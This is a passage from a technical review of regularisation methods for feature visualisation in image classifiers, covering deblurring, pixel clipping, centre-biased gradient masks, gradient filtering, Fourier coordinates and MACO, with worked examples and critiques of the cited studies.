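The boost is very large at fine scales. For a blur of width 1, the formula gives b = exp(−2π²/4) at the highest frequency, so the exact inverse multiplies stripes one pixel wide by about 139. On a pixel grid, where the blur keeps about 1.4% of this pattern, the factor is nearer 70. A checkerboard alternates in both directions, so the factor applies twice, giving about 4,900 even with the smaller figure. Doubling the blur width to 2 raises the factor for stripes to hundreds of millions, enough for the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic, which carries about seven significant digits, to overwhelm the image.

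This also determines which image a researcher should save. In the exact-inverse loop above, the blurred image y contains the same static that plain ascent produces, and the deblurred image x is y with its finest detail multiplied by 70 or more, so saving x would give a worse picture than using no regulariser.

Clipping does not repair this, and it can also destroy the shapes. Suppose an image has a pale area of brightness 0.8 and a dark area of 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and its blurred version also carries striped static of four grey levels out of 255, which is too faint to notice. An exact inverse amplifies the static beyond the full brightness range. Pixels in both areas then alternate between values above 1 and values below 0, and clipping turns them pure white and pure black. Both areas now have an average brightness of 0.5, so the next blur turns them the same uniform grey.

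### False edges

Deblurring can also add lines that were not in the image. Suppose a row of pixels crosses the border between a dark wall and a pale sky, with values 100, 100, 100, 200, 200, 200. Sharpening moves each pixel away from its blurred value by the difference between the two. The last dark pixel has a bright neighbour, so its blurred value is 130 and sharpening lowers it from 100 to 70. The first pale pixel has a blurred value of 170 and rises from 200 to 230. This leaves a dark line on one side of the border and a bright line on the other, known as a halo.

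The halo is small when the filter receives an edge that a blur has just softened, as intended. In the same example, the brightest pixel then reaches only about 203. The 30-level halo appears when the edge is already sharp before the filter runs, which can happen in the loop if a gradient step between the blur and the filter redraws the edge.

A halo left by sharpening can mislead someone looking at a visualisation. Many first-layer filters respond to edges, so a bright line beside an outline may raise the activation of later units. The next gradient step could then strengthen the line, and an artefact of the sharpening filter would look as if it came from maximising the unit's activation. A viewer might mistake a rim around an animal's body for fur catching the light.

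A researcher can check for this kind of contamination with little effort by running the same loop with random numbers in place of the gradient. Any textures or lines that appear both there and in the images for several unrelated units probably come from the filters.

### Deblurring with a limit on the gain

Practical deblurring methods limit the gain and so leave some detail unrecovered. *SharpGAN* lists three early methods for cases where the blur is known: the Wiener filter, the Lucy–Richardson algorithm and methods based on total variation. This is the relevant case for a visualisation loop, because the researcher applies the blur and knows its exact width.

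The Wiener filter replaces the exact gain 1/b with

b/(b² + k),

where k is an estimate of how strong the noise is relative to the image, in terms of squared size. When b² is much larger than k, the k hardly matters and the gain is close to 1/b. When b² is much smaller than k, the gain is close to b/k, which shrinks towards zero as the detail gets finer. The filter restores the patterns that the blur only weakened and gives up on those it nearly erased.

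With k = 0.01, the gain peaks at 5, where b = 0.1. For a blur of width 1, this peak falls on patterns that repeat about every three pixels. For patterns that repeat every two pixels, the gain is 0.7, compared with 139 for the exact inverse. So noise that enters between the blur and the deblurring comes out strongest at a scale of about three pixels, where it may look more like a fine texture than static.

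The Lucy–Richardson algorithm approaches the inverse gradually. It starts with a guess at the sharp image, then repeatedly blurs the guess, compares the result with the blurred image it was given, and corrects the guess. Stopping early limits the gain. The sharpening filter from earlier makes a single, similar correction, but adds it, whereas Lucy–Richardson multiplies by it. In the additive version, n corrections can multiply any pattern by at most n + 1, so one correction at most doubles the static and nine can multiply it by nearly ten.

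Methods based on total variation look for an image with little total variation that matches the blurred one when blurred again. The total variation penalty keeps out the amplified static but also flattens faint texture, for the same reasons as when Nguyen and colleagues used it on its own.

Wang and colleagues' claim depends heavily on which of these is used. Applying a Wiener filter after the blur gives a combined response of b²/(b² + k), so a steady gradient builds up to b²/k times a single step. The table compares this with the earlier options for a blur of width 1, k = 0.01, and a gradient step before the blur.

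| Pattern repeats every | Blur alone | Blur and sharpening | Blur and Wiener filter | Blur and exact inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 12 | 180 | 86 | no limit |
| 10 pixels | 4.6 | 30 | 67 | no limit |
| 4 pixels | 0.41 | 0.99 | 8.5 | no limit |
| 2 pixels | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.005 | no limit |

With the Wiener filter, a four-pixel pattern builds up to about 20 times its strength under blur alone, while the finest static is slightly weaker than before. The four-pixel pattern is also now about 13% as strong as the ten-pixel one, compared with 9% under blur alone. An image made this way could well show whiskers or feathers that blur alone would lose, so a blur-and-deblur loop could quite possibly do what Wang and colleagues reported.

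The same formula shows that the result depends heavily on k. Lowering k from 0.01 to 0.00001, which brings the filter much closer to a true inverse, raises the build-up of two-pixel stripes from 0.005 steps' worth to about 5. More accurate deblurring therefore gives less protection against static. A loop of this type works because its two operations are not exact inverses, and its most important setting is the one that controls how far they are from cancelling out.

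The extra detail also needs checking against real photographs, because the filter lets through any four-pixel pattern in the gradient, whether or not the unit responds to such patterns there. Recognisable whiskers would be encouraging, but showing that they are informative would take a test such as asking people to predict the unit's response to new photographs.

More elaborate deblurring does not remove the difficulty. In *Joint Deep Denoising Prior for Image Blind Deblurring*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2018) worked on photographs whose blur is unknown. They say that existing methods leave heavy noise and artefacts, so they trained a convolutional network to remove noise and built it into the deblurring. This is sensible for photographs, but in a feature visualisation it would introduce a second network whose own training would affect the detail in the image, and a viewer could not tell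 which network had produced a given whisker.

### Related methods and later mentions

At about the same time, Tao, Fu and colleagues (2017), in *空间金字塔分解的深度可视化方法* (roughly, "a deep visualisation method using spatial pyramid decomposition"), argued that ordinary regularisers cannot actively adjust what the image represents. They used a Laplacian pyramid, which splits an image into layers from coarse to fine by subtracting blurred copies from sharper ones. A sharpening filter does the same subtraction, but the pyramid keeps each difference as a separate layer. Tao and colleagues used the Laplacian pyramid to strengthen the low frequencies and a Gaussian pyramid (a stack of increasingly blurred copies) to adjust the high ones. They also normalised the gradient and used momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next.

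They reported better visualisations than existing methods for classes and for single neurons, on several networks. Setting each frequency band directly lets the researcher see how much of each frequency the method keeps. With a blur-and-deblur pair, that balance depends indirectly on the width of the blur and the strength of the deblurring.

Alternating blur and deblur does not seem to have become standard practice. Dai and colleagues, writing almost two years after Wang and colleagues, used blur without deblurring. When Nguyen and colleagues surveyed hand-made regularisers in 2019, their list of ways to suppress high frequencies included total variation, Gaussian blur, the bilateral filter and blurring the gradient, but not deblurring.

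Dou, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding neural network through neuron level visualization*, cite the method in one sentence as a way to avoid high-frequency noise. They place it among the activation maximisation methods, which they consider unsuitable for explaining a network's result on a single input. Their own method splits an input image into single-pixel images and combines them layer by layer according to the network's weights, so that each neuron ends up with a picture of what it has drawn from that input. Because this involves no gradient ascent, there is no high-frequency noise to filter out.

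## Masking pixels and gradients: from clipped pixels to a centre-cropped gradient

Blurring and deblurring treat every part of an image alike, so they can clear away static and still leave three ostrich heads side by side. A gradient mask treats different places differently. It is a grid M of ones and zeros, one for each pixel, which multiplies the gradient before the update:

x ← x + η M∘∇a(x)

The symbol ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Where M is 1, the pixel follows ordinary gradient ascent. Where M is 0, it keeps the value it already had. (In research on adversarial attacks, "gradient masking" means something unrelated, a defence that leaves an attacker without useful gradients.)

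In an early example, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015, *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*) gave a network a photograph of grassland, which it classified as "hay", and ran the ascent only on the pixels inside a marked region. Hay formed there and blended with the surrounding grass. The network still received the whole picture at every step, so the grass outside the region could influence what formed inside it.

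Setting pixels of the image itself to zero is a different operation:

x ← M∘(x + η∇a(x))

A gradient mask preserves whatever lies outside the chosen area, whether that is a photograph, a blurry background or the starting noise, whereas zeroing the pixels there erases it. The clipping methods that Yosinski and colleagues tried in 2015 zero pixels, and they recompute the mask M from the image as it develops.

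### Clipping pixels that seem not to matter

After decay and blur, an image's pixel values are fairly small and vary smoothly, but almost none are zero. Yosinski and colleagues wanted to show only the main object, without the faint patterns that the gradient adds everywhere else.

Their simpler remedy is to calculate the size of each pixel from its three colour values, √(r² + g² + b²), and set the smallest pixels to zero. The threshold is a percentile, so a setting of 50 zeroes half the pixels. Their network receives images with the average ImageNet photograph subtracted, so a zero pixel has the average colour for its position, not black.

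The other remedy clips pixels that contribute little to the activation. The direct way to measure a pixel's contribution is to set it to zero and see how far the activation moves, but a 227 by 227 image would need 51,529 runs of the network for every step. Yosinski and colleagues therefore treated the network as linear near the current image. In that case, removing pixel j changes the activation by roughly

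|Σ xⱼ ∂a/∂xⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the pixel's three colours. One backward pass gives this estimate for every pixel at once.

Size and contribution can rank pixels in opposite orders. A pale pixel with values (60, 60, 60) and gradient (0.001, −0.001, 0.0005) has a size of about 104 but a contribution of only 0.06 − 0.06 + 0.03 = 0.03. A faint pixel with values (5, −3, 2) and gradient (0.1, −0.1, 0.05) has a size of about 6 and a contribution of 0.9. Clipping by size keeps the pale pixel and drops the faint one, and clipping by contribution does the opposite.

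Because the clipping rule uses the absolute value, it also keeps pixels that strongly lower the activation. Yosinski and colleagues could have clipped these pixels, but gradient ascent is already correcting them. Setting them to zero would also be a large change, and the linear estimate is accurate only for small changes.

They did not explain why too much clipping makes the images harder to interpret. One possible reason is that a percentile threshold clips the same share of pixels whatever the size of the object. Clipping 90% of the pixels leaves 5,153, about as many as in a square 72 pixels wide, so a gorilla that covers more pixels than that loses part of its body.

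Clipping at every step also favours areas that become strong early. Suppose the threshold is 10 and a blank pixel gains 1 per step. Without clipping, it would reach 10 after ten steps, but clipping resets it to zero after each one. Areas that happen to be strong early on, partly because of the starting noise, therefore tend to stay, and a limb that needs many small steps to appear may never do so.

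Both rules also discard any part of an object that has the average colour. The pixel values there are near zero, so their norm and estimated contribution are near zero too, however much the unit depends on them.

Clipping doesn't account for where an object appears or how many copies of it there are. Three strong ostrich heads would all pass either test, so clipping can clear the background and still leave the repeated heads.

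### A schedule that favours the centre

In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues addressed the repeats directly with centre-biased regularisation, which gives central pixels more updates than edge pixels over five phases. Most of the effect comes from the first three phases.

| Phase | Steps | Closeness weight λ | Learning rate | Canvas width in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.001 | 11 | 227 |
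| 2 | 150 | 0.08 | 6 | 272 |
| 3 | 150 | 2 | 1 | 327 |

Total variation smoothing follows each ascent step, as in their other images. The weight λ sets how closely the smoothed image must match the unsmoothed one, so a small λ allows heavy smoothing.

**Phase 1** uses very heavy smoothing and large steps on a canvas the size of the network's input. This produces one blurry shape near the middle. In the "milk can" example, the shape has roughly the right outline.

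**Phase 2** enlarges that image by 20%. The network accepts only 227 by 227 pixels, so each step now works on a patch of the canvas. The patch's centre must lie within a small square in the middle of the canvas, whereas ordinary jitter would take the patch from anywhere. The smoothing weakens and the steps become smaller.

**Phase 3** enlarges the image by another 20% and continues with light smoothing and a learning rate of 1. By the end, the image often shows a single, centred object.

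Phase 4 introduces the gradient mask. Nguyen and colleagues crop the gradient from 227 by 227 pixels to its central 127 by 127, about 31% of the pixels, and run 30 steps on the centre of the image. This sharpens the object without changing its surroundings.

**Phase 5** keeps the cropped gradient but lets the patch move anywhere on the canvas for ten steps, to even out the sharpness between the centre and the edges.

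The explicit mask therefore operates for only 40 of the 490 steps, but the updates have favoured the centre of the canvas since phase 2. On a canvas 327 pixels wide, a 227-pixel patch can start at any of 101 positions across. Even under ordinary jitter, a pixel halfway down the left edge would fall inside the patch in only one step out of 101, or about 1.5 times in phase 3, while the central 127 by 127 square would fall inside it every time. Keeping the patch near the middle favours the centre much more, so limited jitter acts as a soft gradient mask. If the patch could move only ten pixels in each direction, a border 40 pixels wide would receive no gradient in phase 3.

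### Why a blurry start fixes one object

The mathematics of total variation helps to explain why heavy smoothing tends to leave a single blob. Consider a disc of radius r that is brighter than its background. Lowering its brightness by d reduces the total variation by 2πr·d, since the outline is 2πr long. In the usual form of the smoothing problem, the cost in closeness is (λ/2)·πr²·d². The best trade-off is

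d = 2/(λr).

Smoothing therefore removes ten times as much brightness from a spot of radius 5 as from one of radius 50. Small scraps of milk can disappear at each step, and only a large shape can gain more brightness from the gradient than it loses to smoothing. Joining shapes also helps, because two equal discs have about 41% more outline than one disc of the same total area.

The blob most likely forms in the centre because the class outputs were trained on photographs with the object in the middle, and because phase 1 has no jitter, which would weaken the effect of position.

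Later phases must add detail without starting new objects, and their weaker smoothing makes that harder. Between phases 1 and 3, λ rises 2,000-fold, so a small fragment loses 2,000 times less brightness at each step. The falling learning rate partly compensates. If the gradients stayed equally large, phase 1 would supply 61% of the total movement in the first three phases and phase 3 only 6%, leaving a new fragment little chance to catch up with the established object. Restricting the gradient to part of the image removes most of the remaining risk, because a fragment cannot grow where the pixels are not updated.

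By eye, the images have far fewer duplicated fragments than those from earlier methods. Nguyen and colleagues did not report a count of fragments or results with each part of the schedule removed in turn, so it is unknown how much the gradient crop contributed. They also cautioned that the method is "not guaranteed to produce a single object only". In their 2019 survey, they wrote more cautiously that centre bias and similar devices had "somewhat improved" coherence but required extra heuristics and settings.

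### Masking the route back through the network

A centre mask can limit the image to one pepper, but it does not determine whether that pepper is red or green. Wei and colleagues had already tried to separate such variants, or *facets*, by masking the network's backward path rather than the pixels.

Their network had five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer below. These layers pass on only positive signals. In the backward pass, this acts as a set of switches, with a one for each active unit and a zero for each silent one. For a class output, the gradient that reaches the last convolutional stage is a product of weights and switches:

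w₈ · m₇ · W₇ · m₆ · W₆ · m₅

The W terms are the weights of the three layers, and w₈ belongs to the chosen class. The m terms are the switches, which the current image normally sets. Wei and colleagues set some of them by hand, so the ascent follows only certain routes.

The switches m₅ have positions, because the last convolutional stage still has a 6 by 6 grid. Opening only part of the grid shows which features in that part of the picture raise the class output. For "terrier", every part produced dog heads. For "monastery", the top produced domes, the middle windows and the bottom doors. This is useful evidence that the class output can respond to different features in different places. The separation is only rough, because a single grid position can depend on an area up to 195 pixels wide.

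The switches m₇ have no positions, and Wei and colleagues used them to select a style. They grouped the network's responses to photographs of one class, took the switches typical of each group, and ran the ascent with those switches fixed. The resulting images of a class differed in scale, angle, colour or content, and the differences were clear for "orange" and "pool table", for example.

They also set the switches in the two hidden fully connected layers at random, turning off half of the units, as some training methods do. Different random choices gave different styles, while changing the starting noise had less effect. This suggests that the variants depend on separate groups of units, although the evidence is a small set of pictures.

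Nguyen and colleagues credited this method as the first to reveal several facets of a unit, but objected that it had shown only two for each class output and could not find them all systematically. They also noted that its images still contained duplicated fragments. Switching units off also changes the function that the ascent maximises, so the image shows what drives the altered network. A researcher should check that it also activates the class output when no units are switched off.

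### What a mask can hide

The repeated fragments may have been a sign that the network had learned only local parts, such as a pepper's shiny green skin. Nguyen and colleagues left that question open in 2019. A centre mask removes the fragments without showing whether the network represents whole peppers. A single central pepper in the finished image is weak evidence that it does, because the schedule would push almost any unit towards one central object.

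That composition is wrong for some units. The "grocery store" photographs that Nguyen and colleagues grouped include rows of produce and shop fronts, and the "bell pepper" ones include single peppers, pairs and heaps. A tiled pattern may best activate a channel averaged over its positions. Images for fully connected hidden units more often show several objects at once. One such image combined a turtle and a scuba diver, and its unit also responded to sharks and whales. An image confined to the centre could make any of these units look like a detector for one thing.

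The centre-biased schedule can also leave out context. For "milk can", it drew one can with no relevant setting. When Nguyen and colleagues started the same schedule from the average of 15 milk can photographs, which showed a blurry brown surface, it drew a can on a table. A reader who saw only the first image might conclude that the network doesn't associate milk cans with any setting.

Nguyen and colleagues have a good defence of the mask, because most ImageNet photographs show one object near the centre. For a class output, the mask therefore produces a composition typical of the training images. An image with twelve lighthouses is further from the typical "beacon" photograph than an image with one. This justifies using the mask to draw a typical example. The defence is weaker when the aim is to find out what the unit has learned, because the composition came from the researcher's knowledge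 of the dataset. It also fails for hidden units and for datasets whose images have no central subject.

Repeating the schedule with the window in a corner is one check that takes little compute and would show how much the mask determines the image. If an equally good milk can forms there, its position in the image is not evidence about the unit.

The other uses the gradient that the mask discards. A step's gain is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared gradient entries, and a masked step gets only the part from inside the mask. If the entries are equally large everywhere, as they might be for a unit that prefers tiling, a 127 by 127 window keeps only 31% of the gain. The mask changes little if nearly all of the squared gradient lies in the centre. A researcher can compute the share of the squared gradient inside the mask at every step with almost no extra computation.

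### Masks applied afterwards, and repeats judged against photographs

Newer methods mostly apply no mask during the ascent and mark the important areas afterwards. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin et al., 2023) averages the pixel gradients from all the steps and uses the result as a transparency map, so that areas the ascent hardly changed fade out. The map can hide repeated or unimportant elements, but it does not change the underlying image. In the paper's experiment with 174 participants, people who saw images with the map were not significantly better at predicting a network's responses than people who saw the same images without it.

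Repeats remain a problem on current networks. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, found them in images from Fel and colleagues' method and from a 2017-style baseline. Their own method adjusts the image until the activations in several layers have the same spread of values as those from real photographs that suit the unit, rather than maximising the unit's activation. For example, if photographs of one pepper strongly activated 6 of the 49 positions in a channel and an image tiled with peppers activated 40, the method would penalise the difference. If the photographs show heaps of peppers, the repeats can stay.

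This comparison ignores where in the channel the strong values occur, so it limits repeats without placing an object in the centre. The composition still comes from the chosen photographs rather than from the unit, but it can differ between units. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues also weight each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, which keeps out background such as the grass that often appears with a bird's beak.

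Images by Görgün and colleagues showed detectors for groups of fruit among the channels most relevant to the "pineapple" class. They took this as a sign of overfitting, since many training photographs for that class show such groups. With a centre mask, the images for these channels would probably have shown a single pineapple.

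## Filtering the gradient instead of the image: Distill, 2017, and after

A mask decides where the gradient may act. A filter can decide which spatial frequencies it may act on, and it can do so without touching the image itself. Write B for a Gaussian blur and g for the gradient ∇a(x). Yosinski and colleagues blurred the whole image after each step, while later methods blur only the step:

Blurring the image: x ← B(x + ηg)

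Blurring the gradient: x ← x + ηBg

Under the first rule, each step blurs the whole image again. With a blur of width 1, a detail drawn at step 1 has by step 100 lost as much as it would in a single blur of width 10. Under the second rule, each step blurs only the new gradient before adding it to the image, so fine detail builds up slowly but is not blurred again.

To see how much this matters in a simple model, suppose that a ten-pixel pattern and a two-pixel pattern each have a strength at which the activation is highest, and that plain ascent closes 10% of the remaining gap to that strength at each step. The table gives the share of that strength that each pattern reaches with a blur of width 1.

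| Method | Pattern repeats every | After 100 steps | After 2,560 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring the image | 10 pixels | 31% | 31% |
| Blurring the image | 2 pixels | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Blurring the gradient | 10 pixels | 100% | 100% |
| Blurring the gradient | 2 pixels | 7% | 84% |

Blurring the image keeps even the broad pattern well below its best strength, because the blur acts as an implicit penalty. If the gradient is blurred instead, the broad pattern can reach full strength and the static stays faint for a while, but most of the static still builds up over a long run. Blurring the gradient also doesn't remove noise from the starting image, so the ascent needs to begin from a nearly uniform one.

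### The same ascent in other coordinates

Blurring the gradient is ordinary gradient ascent on a different set of numbers. Let B^½ be the filter that gives B when applied twice, which for a Gaussian of width 1 is a Gaussian of width 0.71. Describe the image by numbers z, with

x = B^½z.

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is B^½g, so plain ascent on z is

z ← z + ηB^½g.

Applying B^½ to both sides turns z back into x and gives x ← x + ηBg, the second rule above.

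Making a small change in fine detail now takes a large change in z, so the ascent changes fine detail slowly. This rescaling, called preconditioning, does not move the peaks of the activation. The ascent stops only where Bg = 0, and because a Gaussian never multiplies any frequency by exactly zero, Bg = 0 only where g = 0, as in plain ascent. Blurring the image instead of the gradient makes the ascent stop where the gradient balances a penalty, which is usually not at a peak of the activation.

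But a network's activation has many local peaks, and the route determines which one the ascent reaches. *Feature Visualization* describes preconditioning as stretching and shrinking the areas from which the ascent reaches each peak. The steepest direction depends on how we measure the distance between images. If we measure it by the largest change to any one pixel, the steepest direction contains even more fine detail than the ordinary gradient.

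### Who blurred what

Øygard blurred the image, although *Feature Visualization* credits him with blurring the gradient. Each step in his notebook, *DeepDraw*, adds the gradient to the image, clips the pixel values and then blurs the result.

Fel and colleagues nevertheless repeated the credit in 2023. *Understanding Regularization to Visualize Convolutional Neural Networks* (Baust, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) correctly placed Øygard among those who blur the image. But it classed a 2015 paper by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune on fooling networks as gradient blurring, while the Distill article credits the same paper with introducing image blurring. Anyone reproducing an early method should read its code, because blurring the image and blurring the gradient have very different effects over a long run.

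### Levelling the gradient's frequency bands

Alexander Mordvintsev filtered the gradient in a 2016 notebook, *DeepDreaming with TensorFlow*. He reasoned that blurring the image holds back high frequencies until the low ones catch up, which takes many steps, and that boosting the gradient's low frequencies would be quicker.

His method, Laplacian pyramid gradient normalisation, has three stages:

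1. Split the gradient into four bands of detail and a coarse remainder with a Laplacian pyramid, the decomposition that Tao and colleagues also used.
2. Divide each band by its own root-mean-square size, so that all five have a size of 1.
3. Add the bands back together and use the sum as the step.

If the finest band of a gradient has a size of 0.5 and the coarsest 0.02, dividing the first by 0.5 and the second by 0.02 makes them equal in size. A blur would multiply each band by its own fixed factor at every step, whatever the gradient contained.

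Mordvintsev started from a uniform grey image with noise of at most one brightness level out of 255. He ran only ten steps at each of three image sizes, enlarging the image by 40% between sizes, and got smooth images within seconds.

The normalisation can misrepresent what a unit responds to. A unit that responds only weakly to broad shapes has a tiny gradient in the coarse bands, but this method enlarges it to full strength, so the image contains broad shapes that contribute almost nothing to the activation. The step also never shrinks as the ascent nears a peak, so the researcher has to decide when to stop.

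### The Fourier parameterisation

Olah and his co-authors, of whom Mordvintsev was one, replaced these filters with a change of coordinates. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, one for each frequency and direction. In *Feature Visualization*, the ascent adjusts the strengths of these waves instead of the pixels:

x = F⁻¹(w ∘ z)

Here z holds the values that gradient ascent changes, F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into pixels, and w is a fixed weight for each frequency. With these weights, a typical photograph x has equal energy at all frequencies in z. Amplitude in photographs falls roughly as 1/f, so w is also roughly 1/f.

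Olah and colleagues treated colour in the same way. The red, green and blue values of a photograph mostly rise and fall together, so they measured these correlations in the training set and built them into the coordinates. A step along one coordinate then produces a colour change that is common in photographs, an effect that blurring does not have.

The next table compares how fast patterns of different sizes grow under several filters, given equal gradients. Each column is scaled so that a ten-pixel pattern grows at speed 1. The Sobolev filter, which Baust and colleagues proposed, multiplies the gradient's component at each frequency f by 1/(1 + γ(2πf)²), and the table uses γ = 1.

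| Pattern repeats every | Gaussian blur, width 1 | Sobolev filter | Weight 1/f | Weight 1/f² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 1.2 | 1.4 | 10 | 100 |
| 10 pixels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 pixels | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| 2 pixels | 0.009 | 0.13 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

With plain gradient ascent, the Fourier parameterisation gives the results in the last column, because the weight acts once on the gradient and once on the image. Olah and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that divides each coordinate's step by a running average of the size of its gradient. This largely cancels one of the two weights, so their images should grow roughly as in the 1/f column. The 1/f weighting allows far more two-pixel static than a Gaussian blur does. The Fourier coordinates mainly speed up the growth of very broad shapes.

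The remaining protection comes from random transformations. At each of the 2,560 steps, with Adam at a learning rate of 0.05, Olah and colleagues applied these operations in order before computing the gradient:

- pad the image by 16 pixels
- shift it by up to 16 pixels
- scale it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
- shift it again by up to 8 pixels
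- crop off the padding

A 5-degree rotation moves a point 100 pixels from the centre by almost 9 pixels, enough to misalign fine static with the network's grid. The first shift is as large as the 16-pixel grids that deep layers can leave. These transformations do change the objective, since the ascent now optimises the image to activate the unit on average over all of them. Filtering the gradient is only part of the reason the Distill images are clean.

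Olah and colleagues were unsure whether the change of coordinates regularises the image or only speeds up the ascent. Their images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggested that ordinary ascent was moving very slowly towards the same place. But the new coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns even with every other regulariser switched off. The simple model above fits both observations, because a filter that only slows static also leaves less of it in any run of limited length. A longer run without the transformations would help to settle the question, since static would return if the coordinates had only delayed it. Olah and colleagues also warned that fair comparisons are difficult, because each method needs its own settings.

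### Gaussian and Sobolev filters on VGG19

In 2018, Baust and colleagues compared filtering the gradient, the image and both. They borrowed the scheme from medical imaging, where similar filters keep the deformation smooth when software deforms one scan to align it with another.

Their Sobolev filter comes from measuring the distance between images by differences in slope as well as in brightness. As the table shows, a Sobolev filter with γ = 1 lets through about as much four-pixel detail as a Gaussian of width 1, but about 14 times as much two-pixel detail.

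They visualised the "king crab" class of VGG19 with 160 steps, filters of 11 by 11 pixels and a jitter of only two pixels. The Sobolev filter gave crisper details than the Gaussian wherever it was applied. Filtering only the gradient produced only fine detail, while filtering the image, or both, produced coarse and fine structure. Filtering both also brought out people in the background holding the crab, as in some of the training photographs.

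The comparison of the two filters is less informative than it looks because Baust and colleagues matched them by their extent on the pixel grid. A Sobolev filter with the same extent has a sharper central peak, so it would pass more fine detail on any network. They also judged these images by eye.

They did measure something in a second experiment, where the ascent tried to reconstruct a photograph from its activations in one layer. A different network then classified the reconstruction. With 1,000 photographs, one from each ImageNet class, the results depended on the network:

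| Reconstruction | VGG19 layer, classified by DenseNet121 | DenseNet121 layer, classified by VGG19 |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 44.0% | 5.9% |
| Filtering the gradient | 43.5% | 4.5% |
| Filtering the gradient and the image | 13.8% | 10.4% |

Filtering the image as well lost most of the useful information from VGG19 but more than doubled the score on DenseNet121, a much deeper network. This would make sense if the deeper network's gradients contain so much noise that slowing it is not enough, though accuracy was low in every DenseNet121 run. The experiment used only Sobolev filters, so it gives no evidence on whether they are better than Gaussian ones.

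### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO, 2023

The Fourier parameterisation only slows the build-up of static, and this weakness became clear with newer networks. Fel and colleagues used it to visualise all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and lets each patch use information from all the others. On average, the resulting images had much more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. The researchers had not seen this with older networks such as VGG, and suggested that the method's boost to low frequencies stops working when a network is too deep.

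Their alternative, magnitude constrained optimisation (MACO), prevents fine detail from exceeding a fixed amount. Each wave has a magnitude r, which is its strength, and a phase φ, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over a set of photographs such as ImageNet and changes only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}), with r fixed

Experiments on human vision had suggested that people recognise objects mainly by phase. Fixing the magnitudes still allows sharp edges, because an edge forms wherever waves of many frequencies line up. It also prevents the ascent from raising the activation by increasing the image's total contrast, which the magnitudes determine.

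MACO is a preconditioner with an added constraint that fixes the strength of each wave, so the part of the gradient that would change that strength has no effect. A small change to a wave's phase changes the image in proportion to the wave's strength, r, so strong, broad waves change the image more than weak, fine ones.

Each of the 256 steps adds slight random noise and enlarges a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average. These two operations replace the ten transformations that Fel and colleagues used for the Fourier baseline. They compared the methods on 500 class images for each of three networks. FlexiViT is a ViT that accepts patches of different sizes, and ResNetV2 is convolutional. Each cell shows the MACO score, then the Fourier score.

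| Network | Distance from photographs of the class (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Classified correctly by six other networks, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | 1473 / 1815 | 231 / 250 | 81% / 40% |
| ViT | 1097 / 1817 | 242 / 258 | 64% / 40% |
| ResNetV2 | 1248 / 1837 | 313 / 318 | 91% / 38% |

FID compares a set of generated images with a set of photographs, using the features of a separate classifier. MACO scores best in every comparison, but only by a little on FID. All three scores also favour images that look like photographs, and MACO starts with the frequencies of an average photograph. The last column also favours images that show what networks have in common, so an image that accurately showed a peculiarity of one ViT could score badly there.

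MACO's constraint looks less effective when the other parts of the method are removed one at a time on FlexiViT. Without the transparency map, the crops and the noise, MACO's FID rose from 211 to 324.5, slightly worse than the 312.5 of the Fourier method without its transformations. Removing the crops caused most of that rise. The activation also rose, from 5.1 to 11.7, so the images that activated the class output most were further from photographs.

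In the experiment, 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden and chose the one that the network favoured. The odds of a correct choice were about 1.9 times as high with MACO images (without the transparency map) as with Fourier images. Fourier images did not help significantly more than no images. The experiment is better evidence than the scores because it measures what people learn about the network. No group saw natural exemplars, so the study can't show whether MACO images are worth making when photographs are available.

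### What a natural spectrum costs

Blurring the image, filtering the gradient and fixing the magnitudes all use the fact that photographs contain little fine detail, but they enforce it to different degrees. If a unit responds much more strongly to fine detail, a long enough ascent can still add that detail to the image through a gradient filter. MACO, which fixes the magnitudes, keeps the amount of fine detail at the average for photographs however long the ascent runs.

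The average spectrum also matches many individual photographs poorly. A snowfield has much less fine detail than a gravel path, but MACO gives both the same amount. A unit that responds to evenly spaced stripes would be shown most clearly by an image with nearly all its energy at one frequency. MACO spreads the energy over every frequency, which adds patterns that may be irrelevant to the unit's response. The constraint also doesn't fix where the detail goes, so the ascent can still concentrate it in one small patch.

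Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the spectrum of natural images, especially if it reveals a spurious feature the network relies on, and that such an image would score worse on their own measures.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

The 2017 recipe is still in use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran 1,000 steps of Fourier ascent with random shifts, scalings and rotations on three convolutional networks and a ViT. MobileNet, the smallest, produced repeated ladybirds and butterflies, while the ViT gave diffuse images without clear boundaries. They attributed the diffuse images to the way a ViT combines information from the whole picture. Another possible explanation is that the method suits ViTs badly, given the failure that Fel and colleagues measured on one. Zhu and Cangelosi judged the images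 by eye, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations. VITAL, the 2025 method of Görgün and colleagues, instead matches the spread of activations found in real photographs.

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied the technique to Stable Diffusion 1.5, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. They optimised the compressed version of the image that the generator works on, and multiplied each frequency f of the gradient by 1/f. This filter improved or tied nearly every comparison, but the ascent still collapsed into high-frequency noise on every channel they tested unless it started from an image in which the generator had already amplified the chosen feature.

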